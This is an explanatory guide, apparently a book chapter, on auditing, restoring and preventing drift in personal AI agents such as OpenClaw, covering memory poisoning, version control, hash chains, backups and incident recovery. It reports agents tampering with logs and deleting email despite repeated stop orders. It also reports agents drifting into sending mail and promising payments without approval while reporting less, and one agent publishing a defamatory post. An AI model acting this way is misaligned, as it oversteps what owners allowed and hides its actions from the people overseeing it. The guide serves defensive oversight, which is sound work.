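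The reason an agent gives for a change is weak evidence, because whatever misled the model into making the edit can also shape the reason. It is still worth keeping, mainly to compare with the edit. For example, the owner should worry if the reason given is "Tidied wording" but the edit adds a payment rule.

When OpenClaw saves a memory it collected automatically, its code records which session the memory came from, and the model never handles that information. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, each indexed piece of memory also has an origin class (owner, agent, untrusted or system) stored outside its text, so wording that attributes a memory to the owner can't raise its trust level.

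### Version control and protected logs

Git, the version control system most programmers use, suits an agent's text files. Each commit saves a snapshot with a date, an author and a message, and the owner can compare any two snapshots line by line. OpenClaw sets up a Git repository for a new workspace if the computer has Git, but it doesn't commit on a fixed schedule. Commits depend on the owner's instructions and the workspace's conventions, so an owner may find a repository with no useful history.

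Having a separate program commit every night is better than relying on the agent, which would choose when to commit and what message to write. But a nightly commit combines all of a day's edits and doesn't show what the agent had read. Memoir's *OpenClaw Plugin* describes an alternative, a third-party memory store in which every write is a commit that the owner can inspect and trace.

An agent with a shell can rewrite or delete the history of a Git repository in its workspace. To guard against this, the owner can use a credential the agent can't read to copy commits to a second repository that refuses rewritten history.

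The same applies to append-only logs, which accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. Something outside the agent has to enforce that, such as another computer or a host that takes entries from the agent's container but doesn't let the agent edit them. Pirch and colleagues got three of their four agents to tamper with logs.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length value, and a good one makes it infeasible to find a second text with the same value. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

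*hᵢ = H(eᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)*

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ∥ denotes joining end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, *h₀*.

In a toy version, each entry has a code number, and its hash is the last two digits of seven times the previous hash plus the code. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
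| 28 September: "Keep drafts short" added to USER.md | 14 | 7 × 0 + 14 = 14 | 14 |
| 5 October: supplier rule added to USER.md | 52 | 7 × 14 + 52 = 150 | 50 |
| 12 October: Monday job's prompt changed | 33 | 7 × 50 + 33 = 383 | 83 |

If someone alters the second entry so that its code becomes 51, its hash should be 49 and the third should be 76. The log still has 50 and 83, so the check fails. Deleting the second entry also fails, because the third would then need a hash of 31. Inserting an entry or swapping two has the same effect. (With only two digits, a forger would get lucky about once in a hundred tries. SHA-256, a common real hash function, has 2^256 possible values.)

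The hash chain has three important weaknesses. Someone could remove entries from the end, and the shorter chain would still be valid. Anyone who can write to the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the program logged everything that happened.

A simple remedy for the first two weaknesses is to keep the latest hash somewhere else. If the harness had sent "83" to the owner's phone on 12 October, neither a shortened nor a recalculated log would match it. Another option is a keyed hash, which nobody can recalculate without a secret key. Bernstein, a program that includes an approval gate for agents, keeps this key outside the log's folder so that an attacker who can write to the log can't also read or replace the key. But an attacker who controls the program that holds the key can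 make it sign false entries.

In Git, each commit's hash covers the files and the previous commit's hash. An owner who writes down the latest hash each week can later check that nobody has rewritten the commits before it.

### Ten versions of a learned skill

OpenClaw keeps its most complete history for learned skills. As of late November 2026, it saves a full copy of a skill before every change, including archiving and restoring, and keeps the newest 10 copies of each. A separate feed holds the newest 500 changes per agent and shows who changed which skill, when and why. For changes the agent made, the agent writes the reason itself.

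OpenClaw keeps only ten saved copies, so later edits can displace the last clean one. Suppose an edit adds a bad line to version A of the inbox skill, the last clean version, and turns it into B. OpenClaw saves A before making that edit, saves B before the next one, and so on. After nine further edits, the saved copies run from A to J. The tenth further edit saves K and drops A. All ten remaining copies then contain the bad line, unless someone has noticed and removed it.

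For a skill that changes once a week, this takes more than two months. But an agent can make several corrections in one conversation, and maintenance uses up copies too. In automatic mode, a daily process called the skill diet shortens one oversized skill per agent, and each shortening counts as a change. A misled agent could also make ten trivial edits in a row.

Restoring a version also adds a saved copy, because OpenClaw saves the current text first. This is good design because the owner can undo a restore, but it makes trial and error risky. If ten copies are saved and the clean one is the oldest, restoring any other copy would delete the clean one. The owner should compare versions in the skill's History tab before restoring one.

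Entries in the feed usually last longer than the saved copies. An agent with 20 skills could change each of them 25 times before the oldest entry disappeared. An owner may therefore see that a background review changed the inbox skill on 5 October, and the stated reason, but have no way to see the earlier text. Regular backups of the skills folder solve this, but they should be kept where the agent can't reach them. OpenClaw stores its saved copies beside the skills, where an unsandboxed agent with a shell can reach them.

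### Memory, rules and schedules

OpenClaw keeps one trust record each for MEMORY.md and USER.md instead of a list of changes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the record holds the file's hash, its origin class, and the time and session of the latest edit made with OpenClaw's own file tools. OpenClaw marks the whole file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically if the agent edits it in a turn that isn't the owner's, or after receiving a network result in the same turn.

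In principle, this blocks the supplier rule. The job reads mail from the network and then edits USER.md, so later sessions start without that file and the owner's real preferences in it. The first thing the owner notices may be that drafts are long again. The mark depends on what happened in the same turn as the edit, so an edit might go unmarked if the agent reads an email in one turn and saves something from it in the owner's next turn.

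The record is less useful for finding out what happened. It covers only the latest edit, so if the agent has since added a harmless preference, the record points to that session instead of the one on 5 October. It also misses edits made through the shell or a text editor. OpenClaw detects those only the next time its own tools edit the file, when the file no longer matches the stored hash. It then marks the file as untrusted. An owner who corrects MEMORY.md by hand can trigger this by accident.

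OpenClaw describes this record only for those two files. AGENTS.md and SOUL.md depend on Git instead. This gap matters because Li and colleagues found that SOUL.md was the easiest file to poison and that poisoning AGENTS.md did the most damage.

By default, a background process called dreaming also rewrites MEMORY.md, merging and replacing older entries. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, dreaming leaves out material marked as untrusted and writes summaries to DREAMS.md for people to review. It keeps the source sessions of the entries it merges and temporarily keeps copies from before its rewrites.

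Records of scheduled jobs are less detailed. OpenClaw stores jobs in its shared database and records who created each one. When an administrator asks to manage jobs through the agent, it logs the method used and whether the request succeeded. The guide to managing jobs doesn't mention any history of a job's prompts, so if the agent rewrites the Monday job's prompt, the old wording is lost unless a backup has it.

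Changes to settings are easier to trace and undo. OpenClaw's *Config basics* describes a rotating set of backups, a last-known-good copy, and saved copies of files that OpenClaw rejected or replaced during repairs. OpenClaw's code change *fix(config): log config overwrite audits* added a log entry for each overwrite, with the file's hash before and after. The last-known-good copy may still be unsafe, because OpenClaw's checks are meant to catch broken files, and a setting that turns off command approval is valid.

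### The audit ledger

OpenClaw also keeps a general log of what its agents do. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the log records by default when each run and tool action started and finished, and how it ended. It never stores prompts, filenames, tool arguments or results. The log might show that an agent used its editing tool at 08:04, but not whether it edited USER.md or a shopping list.

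Leaving the full text of emails out of the ledger protects the owner's privacy, since anyone who stole a log containing it could read the owner's mail. But without that text, the ledger can only help to date a change that the owner has found some other way. It goes back at most 30 days and holds at most 100,000 rows, so on 20 November it contains nothing from 5 October. Records of messages are off by default.

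A full queue, a storage failure or a crash can make the ledger lose entries, so OpenClaw warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing." OpenClaw keeps the ledger on by default because a log turned on only after an incident has no record of it. The same argument applies to Git commits and backups.

### Hermes Agent, NanoClaw and Moltis

Nous Research's Hermes Agent can take a snapshot of the working folder before it changes files. According to the source file *Checkpoint Manager*, file edits and destructive shell commands trigger a snapshot at most once per turn, and the mechanism is not visible to the model. The owner can view the differences before rolling back, and Hermes first saves the current state so that the owner can undo the rollback. The listed triggers don't include the tool for managing skills, so these snapshots may not cover changes to skills.

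For skills from a public hub, Nous Research records the source, a hash of the content, the scanner's findings and the time. Hermes can therefore detect when a skill has changed since the owner installed it. Owners can also turn on an approval step for skill changes, which shows them a full comparison of the old and new text, and memory has a similar setting. Nous Research's example record for a scheduled job includes the current prompt, the creation time and the last run, but no earlier versions of the prompt.

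NanoClaw's approval cards leave a record in the chat, but changes to memory and standing instructions don't need one. The host stores those files, so an owner can set the host to commit them to a Git repository that the containers can't access.

Moltis, another personal agent, covers more of these changes automatically. According to its *Checkpoints* page, it takes a snapshot before creating, editing or deleting a skill, before saving or removing a memory, and before the automatic save that precedes summarising a long conversation. It also groups file changes by turn, so one command can undo all the changes that followed from a single message.

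### Backups and updates

A backup covers several layers at once. OpenClaw's *Backup* describes full archives that include settings, credentials, databases, learned skills and the workspace, unless the owner leaves the workspace out. OpenClaw can also save its databases to Git as text, with a commit for each backup. Because scheduled jobs are in the shared database, daily Git backups should show which day a job's prompt changed. The owner has to turn on scheduled backups, but OpenClaw's `doctor` command gives a reminder if the last successful one is more than 14 days old.

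A backup can faithfully preserve a poisoned file. Suppose the owner backs up daily and uses the retention settings from OpenClaw's own example, which keep the newest backup from each of the last 7 days, 4 weeks and 12 months. On 20 November, this is what remains:

| Kept as | Dates | Contains the rule from 5 October? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14 to 20 November | Yes |
| Weekly | 1, 8, 15 and 20 November | Yes |
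| Monthly | 31 October and 20 November | Yes |
| Monthly | 30 September and earlier | No |

The newest clean backup is more than seven weeks old. Restoring all of it would also remove everything useful the agent has learned since, so comparing individual files from it with the current ones is usually better. An owner who had kept only the last seven days of backups would have no clean copy.

Checking the archive doesn't help here. OpenClaw verifies an archive's structure and databases but, according to its *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, doesn't tie ordinary files to hashes of their contents, so someone could alter MEMORY.md inside an archive undetected. Even with hashes, the check would only show that a file hadn't changed since OpenClaw backed it up. The Gateway also needs access to the offsite storage to run scheduled backups, so a misled agent with a shell might be able to delete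 the backups. Storage that refuses deletions for a fixed period would prevent that.

Program updates also need backups, because an owner who wants to go back after a bad update may need the databases from before it. To keep an old program from damaging new data, OpenClaw won't install a version that declares support only for databases older than those on the computer, and no version will open a database newer than it can handle. OpenClaw keeps the original databases when it converts them and includes them in its archives by default. Updating or reinstalling the program doesn't remove a false rule from the workspace.

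### Recovering after a suspected compromise

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells operators to contain the problem, replace credentials, check logs and settings, and collect evidence for a report. It has no step for restoring memory, skills or schedules. *Security*, a chapter in an online collection of guides to running agents, puts stopping the damage first, preserving evidence second and fixing the cause third. A fuller sequence for a personal agent would be:

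1. Stop the agent and its scheduled runs. In OpenClaw, this means stopping the Gateway, not asking the agent to pause. OpenClaw catches up on missed jobs when it starts again, so the owner should set `cron.enabled` to false before restarting it.
2. Preserve the evidence. With the Gateway stopped, copy the workspace, the state folder and the logs to another computer. An ordinary OpenClaw archive isn't enough, because it leaves out many transcript and log files. The default log folder is under `/tmp`, which some systems clear on restart, so this copy should come before any reboot.
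3. Find the first bad change. Work backwards from the harmful action through Git, the skill feed and the transcripts. If the bad line stayed in place once it appeared, the owner can check the middle commit, discard half the history and repeat, which takes about six checks for 60 daily commits. The agent shouldn't do this work, since it would load the poisoned files first.
4. Restore every affected layer to a version from before that change. OpenClaw restores archives only into a new or empty folder, which gives the owner a chance to read the files before using them.
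5. Replace the credentials the agent could reach, including those for the Gateway, the messaging accounts, the mail service and the model provider.
6. Review what the agent did between the first bad change and the moment it stopped. Then turn the jobs back on one at a time, after reading each prompt.

OpenClaw's guide deals with credentials much earlier, which is right for stolen keys because a thief can use them even while the agent is off. But if the owner puts new keys into an installation that still has a malicious skill, the skill can steal those too. The owner can avoid this by revoking the old keys at the start and giving the agent new ones only after the restore.

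Where possible, the review in step 6 should rely on the records of outside services, such as the mailbox's sent folder or the bank's statement, because the agent usually can't edit those. It also helps if the agent has its own accounts. If it uses the owner's login, the owner has to work out which of them sent each email. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* describes an agent that works for organisations and whose actions appear under separate service accounts in each connected tool's log.

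Restoring a backup can't undo some of an agent's actions. If the agent added a forwarding rule to the mailbox, the mail provider stores that rule, and it keeps working after every file on the owner's computer is clean. According to OpenClaw, rewinding a chat leaves changed files and sent messages as they are.

### Why restoring one file isn't enough

By 20 November, the supplier rule may also be in the Monday job's prompt and the inbox skill, either of which can put it back into USER.md. If the conversation in which the agent read the email is still open and the owner continues it after restoring USER.md, the model still has the email in its context and can save the rule again. Starting a new session avoids this, but copies can also remain in daily notes and search indexes.

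OpenClaw's `memory forget` command can remove some of these copies. The owner selects a session, a participant or a source such as Gmail, and can preview the deletions. The command deletes the memory entries that OpenClaw can trace to those sessions, along with the matching index data, and stops automatic collection from bringing them back. If an entry combines a selected session with other sources, the command removes the whole entry, so the owner may lose some genuine memories.

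The command can't reliably find text the agent reworded or wrote directly into a file. The supplier rule is that kind of edit. The command's report may list USER.md as a file to review, but the owner has to find the sentence in it.

Restoring the file can also trigger OpenClaw's own protection, because OpenClaw treats copying the clean USER.md from the September backup as an outside edit. If the file was already marked untrusted, the agent's later edits won't clear the mark. If it wasn't, the agent's next edit will add the mark, because the file no longer matches the stored hash. Either way, the agent may ignore the clean file. The owner can check for this by running `openclaw doctor` after the restore and again after the agent's next edit.

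## Drift from what the owner wanted

Restoring an earlier version helps when one bad edit has spoiled a good file. Sometimes no such edit exists, because the agent has moved away from its owner's wishes a little at a time. This gradual movement is called drift. A planted instruction can start it, but so can ordinary use, in at least four ways:

- A summary of a long conversation leaves out one of the owner's rules.
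- The agent saves a one-time exception as a standing rule.
- The agent learns to do whatever earns approval or gets the task finished.
- Many small edits add up to something the owner would have refused.

### A rule the summary leaves out

A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation approaches that limit, most popular agents have a model summarise it and then continue from the summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Developers call this compaction. A rule that the owner gave only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

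This apparently happened to Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February 2026. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. A screenshot shows her ordering it to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

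Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reported that more than 200 emails were deleted, and Fortune reported that an entire inbox was, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists only a reported attempt to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain, since the explanation relies on Yue's account. The summary may have omitted her instruction, as she believes, or it may have kept a version that the model did not follow.

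Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. They gave the agent a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete messages, and much the same instruction. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of the 100 sessions it deleted email without approval afterwards.

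The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where it survived. These results make Yue's explanation plausible, but they can't confirm what happened on her computer.

Stronger models also lose rules in summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

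Yet compacting earlier and more often barely changed how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover most of what it forgets by rereading its own files, but a rule from the conversation exists nowhere else. An owner could therefore see weeks of good work without any sign that the agent had lost a rule.

The obvious precaution is to put lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads, such as AGENTS.md, not just in the chat. This keeps the rules from being deleted but doesn't stop them from fading. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the two. A rule fades when it is still in the context but the model follows it less reliably as the conversation grows. Even when Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent deleted email without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

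### An exception that becomes a rule

Suppose the owner of the Monday inbox job is boarding a plane and writes, "Just send the plumber's one, I trust you." The agent sends it, then adds "Trusts the agent to send replies when travelling" to USER.md. The owner gave permission for only one email, but the agent may send every reply on the next trip.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a simulated customer service job. An agent running Qwen2.5-72B handled requests over 100 rounds, storing its actions and the customers' ratings. The researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then started to associate refunds with high ratings.

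Each test used only ten requests, so the results are rough. But if a single incident can change an agent this much, a careful check in its first month is weak evidence of how it will behave in its third month.

### Learning to please and learning to finish

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory contained past successes with a shortcut that would hurt the user or the business if used for the new request. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, no model did. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

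The researchers then told the agents to treat memories as references and make independent decisions. The average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, still far above the agents' starting rate of zero.

In another of their experiments, with no customers to please, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and summarised the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and successfully complied with 20.6%.

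*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this comes from the lessons themselves or just from a longer prompt. The agents learned only from harmless web tasks, then received harmful requests. A control condition replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests each agent carried out.

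| Model | Before learning | With lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons account for nearly all of the increase. They mostly described how to get things done, because very few tasks had given the agents a reason to record when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. The rates also didn't recover over time, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

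An agent can also learn to save effort. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), agents could answer maths problems directly and lose 0.2 points, or use a coding tool and lose 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Because the tool loses an extra 0.5 points, it is worth using on a hard problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 5.0). On an easy problem it would have to add about 42 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 1.2), so an agent that usually gets easy problems right should skip it.

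The agents learned that lesson and applied it too widely. One small model, Qwen3-4B, had extra training to use the tool where appropriate. Before it gained any experience with easy problems, it used the tool on 57% of hard problems and got 59% of them right. After five rounds of that experience, it used the tool on 17% of hard problems and got 45% right, below the 50% that the same model got without the extra training. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 59% to 47%.

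### How close the experiments come to a personal agent

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent use a similar mechanism, turning finished work into written lessons and showing them to the model later without changing its weights. The test conditions are less similar to ordinary use. Han and colleagues gave their agents an explicit score after each choice, whereas an owner gives thanks, complaints or silence. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for their 40 cases themselves, so the 60% figure measures the effect of a misleading memory, not how often agents acquire one.

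Zhao and colleagues measured obedience to harmful requests, which most owners never make. An owner would care more about whether the agent acts when it should have asked first. A general bias towards acting would plausibly affect both behaviors, but the study didn't test that. The models are also old by late 2026, and none of these experiments followed a real owner's agent over months. The experiments give good reason to expect drift in personal agents, but we can't estimate from them how fast it happens.

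### Ten reasonable edits

The Monday inbox job can drift even if someone looks at every change. Suppose the owner's original rule was "Sort my inbox and draft replies. I send them myself." Over several months, the agent makes these edits:

| Edit | New rule | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep drafts to three sentences | The owner found them too long |
| 2 | List appointment confirmations first, as "routine" | The owner always sent those at once |
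| 3 | Send a routine reply when the owner types "send" | The owner asked for this on a busy morning |
| 4 | Let one "send" cover all routine replies | The owner had typed it six times in a row |
| 5 | Treat a thumbs-up as "send" | The owner had reacted that way twice |
| 6 | Count delivery questions as routine | The owner had approved several unchanged |
| 7 | Send routine replies without waiting | The owner hadn't rejected one in a month |
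| 8 | Count payment dates for known suppliers as routine | They resembled the delivery questions |
| 9 | Report only the number of routine replies sent | The owner wanted a shorter report |
| 10 | Leave out the number | It was about the same every week |

The agent now promises payment dates to suppliers in the owner's name without mentioning it. An owner who compares version 10 with version 9 sees only that an unremarkable number has disappeared from a report. Version 10 is plainly unacceptable when compared with the owner's statement, "I send them myself". A strict reviewer might have rejected edit 7, but by then a thumbs-up was enough to send a whole batch, so the edit looked like a small change.

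A little arithmetic shows why reviewing each edit isn't enough. Let *d* be the distance between two versions, as the owner would judge it, and suppose the owner accepts any edit of size 1 or less. After *n* edits, the only guarantee is

*d(V₀, Vₙ) ≤ n*

Ten accepted edits can therefore move the agent a distance of 10, even if the owner would have rejected any change larger than 3 or 4 at the start. Edits in random directions partly cancel out, and typically leave the agent about √10, or 3.2, from the original. This doesn't happen when something pushes all the edits in the same direction, as do the bias towards acting that Zhao and colleagues found and an owner's dislike of interruptions.

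The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the version before it. The owner should write the baseline, because a baseline the agent wrote may already contain its misunderstandings. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit it, or the baseline will drift too.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes automating the comparison by measuring the distance between embeddings (numerical representations) of the agent's current memory and of a fixed reference record. This could flag a file that has changed a lot, but it is a crude measure of meaning. "Ask before paying" and "Pay before asking" are opposite instructions, but they may get similar embeddings because they contain nearly the same words. For short rules about money or about what the agent sends, a person or a model should compare the sentences themselves.

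### Who wrote MJ Rathbun's rules?

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published much of the operator's statement on The Shamblog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own scheduled jobs. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually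 answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days after it was published.

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the rules "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator didn't know when those two rules were added or changed, but mentioned that the agent had spent time early on on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

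Shambaugh found evidence of both an AI and a human author. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to update the file, and many of the lines read like a model's writing. Other lines sound human and contain human mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" The free-speech rule, one of the two the operator couldn't account for, misspells "amendment". That suggests a person wrote the wording, though the agent could have copied it from a message. The agent's own account doesn't settle the question, since it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

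Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. In the first case, he thought it most likely that the operator supplied several lines of the file and the agent edited and added others. He did not give separate odds for who wrote most of the file.

The case is weaker evidence of drift than it first appears, because the operator is unverified, the SOUL.md could be incomplete or invented, and the only activity logs are the agent's public actions on GitHub. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the agent behaved roughly as configured, and the main failure was careless supervision. If the agent wrote them, other agents on Moltbook may have influenced it. Han and colleagues found that small models copied each other's collusion in a game where collusion was easily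 rewarded, but that is very different from rewriting a persona file.

The file required the agent to tell its user about any change to the file. Either the agent didn't, or the operator, who mostly sent replies of five to ten words, didn't take note. Shambaugh compared the file with OpenClaw's default and could see what was different, but not which differences the operator had wanted. A dated version history would have shown when each line was added, and a baseline in the operator's own words would have shown whether it belonged there.

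### Protecting the owner's rules

The simplest countermeasure is a file of rules that the owner writes and the agent can't edit. The harness loads this file in every session, and it should stay short enough that the harness doesn't truncate it. For the inbox job, it might contain only "Never send email without my approval" and "Never agree to a payment".

This protects the wording of the rules but not how the model interprets them. The agent can still write "A thumbs-up counts as approval" in USER.md, which the model will read together with the rules file. Where the harness can enforce a rule, for example by withholding the tool for sending mail, that is safer than any written instruction.

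Owners also give rules in conversation and won't always remember to copy them into a file. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and copy lasting constraints into a separate list, which the harness added to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and the main model chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice tests, up from about 54%. Because the small model read only the user's messages, a web page or email couldn't add to the list directly. Such a list would still need a way to retire old rules, since "don't act until I tell you to" should end when the owner says to go ahead.

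### Asking the owner and testing the agent

An agent can still record new beliefs outside a protected file. To find them, a fresh session could read all the persistent files once a month and list in plain words what the agent now does without asking. The owner would compare this list with the baseline and confirm or correct each line. This can catch effects that appear only when edits are combined, such as a thumbs-up rule in USER.md and a broad definition of "routine" in a skill.

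The weakness is that a model writes the list and a busy owner may approve it without reading it closely. Once the owner has confirmed a drifted rule, it looks deliberate. Concrete questions should work better than general statements. "May I tell a supplier when you'll pay?" is harder to approve without thinking than "Handle routine supplier correspondence".

Regression tests check what the agent does rather than what its files contain. Software developers rerun these tests after each change to make sure old behaviour still works. For the inbox job, the owner could keep a set of invented emails with the right outcome for each, and run the agent on them in a test account. Shao and colleagues tested for drift this way every 10 rounds, and Zhao and colleagues every 20 steps.

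Small test sets often miss drift. If a drifted agent mishandles 5% of messages, ten test emails have a 40% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.95^10), while 50 have a 92% chance. The tests also need to resemble real use. Yue's agent passed weeks of trials on an inbox too small to trigger compaction, in which the harness summarises a long session, so a useful test would include a session long enough to trigger it. The agent should run the tests on a copy of its files, because otherwise it may save lessons from invented emails.

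### OpenClaw's skill diet

OpenClaw has a specific check against losing rules when it shortens a learned skill. The process, which OpenClaw calls a skill diet, worked like this in late November 2026:

1. OpenClaw picks a skill whose main file is over 12 KB and hasn't changed for a day.
2. The agent's primary model moves sections that only some tasks need into separate reference files and tightens the rest. It isn't supposed to add rules.
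3. OpenClaw copies the moved sections word for word, checks the links and requires the main file to shrink by at least 20%.
4. A separate model call compares the original and the rewrite rule by rule. It looks for rules that the rewrite dropped, weakened or added, and for rules that moved to a file the agent wouldn't open when they apply.
5. If the reviewer finds a problem, the model gets one chance to repair it. If a second review still finds one, OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged.

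This is a sensible design, especially the check for misplaced rules. A rule such as "Never archive mail from the landlord" could survive word for word in a reference file and still have no effect, because the agent never opens that file while sorting newsletters. Leaving the skill alone after a failed repair is also the right default, since losing a rule may be worse than spending some extra money on a long skill.

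The reviewer uses the same primary model as the writer, so the two may miss the same errors. OpenClaw's documentation gives no figure for how often the reviewer misses a lost rule. The check also compares the rewrite only with the previous version. If a background review weakened the landlord rule last week, the diet will preserve the weaker rule. Also comparing the rewrite with an owner's baseline would catch that, but it would make the prompt longer.

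### When the owner wants the agent to change

Some drift is the adaptation owners wanted when they installed the agent. Few people can state all their preferences in advance, and many discover them only when a draft annoys them, for example by being too long. An agent that kept strictly to its first instructions would keep writing long drafts. Restoring an agent's caution can also make it less useful. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of refusing harmful tasks, the agents took fewer unsafe actions but also completed fewer harmless tasks.

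Whether a change is welcome depends partly on where it came from. In the inbox example, the owner complained about long drafts and asked to be able to type "send". Nobody asked the agent to promise payment dates. It also inferred that it could send without waiting because the owner hadn't objected for a month, which is poor evidence of consent, particularly if the owner has stopped reading the reports.

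How closely a change needs checking also depends on what it affects. If the agent adopts a new tone or sorting order, the owner will see the result and can complain. A rule that lets the agent act without asking, or report less, removes the owner's chance to notice a mistake. Such rules are worth comparing with the baseline even when the agent has a good reason for them. When the agent draws a lesson from experience, it helps to test that lesson outside the original situation, as Han and colleagues did when they moved from easy problems to hard ones.

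The most direct test is to show the owner the original rule, the current one and an example of what the agent would now do. If the owner is happy with the agent sending appointment confirmations, the baseline should change to allow it, perhaps to "You may send appointment confirmations, but list each one in the report." The agent can then keep sending them, and the next comparison will still flag the payment dates.
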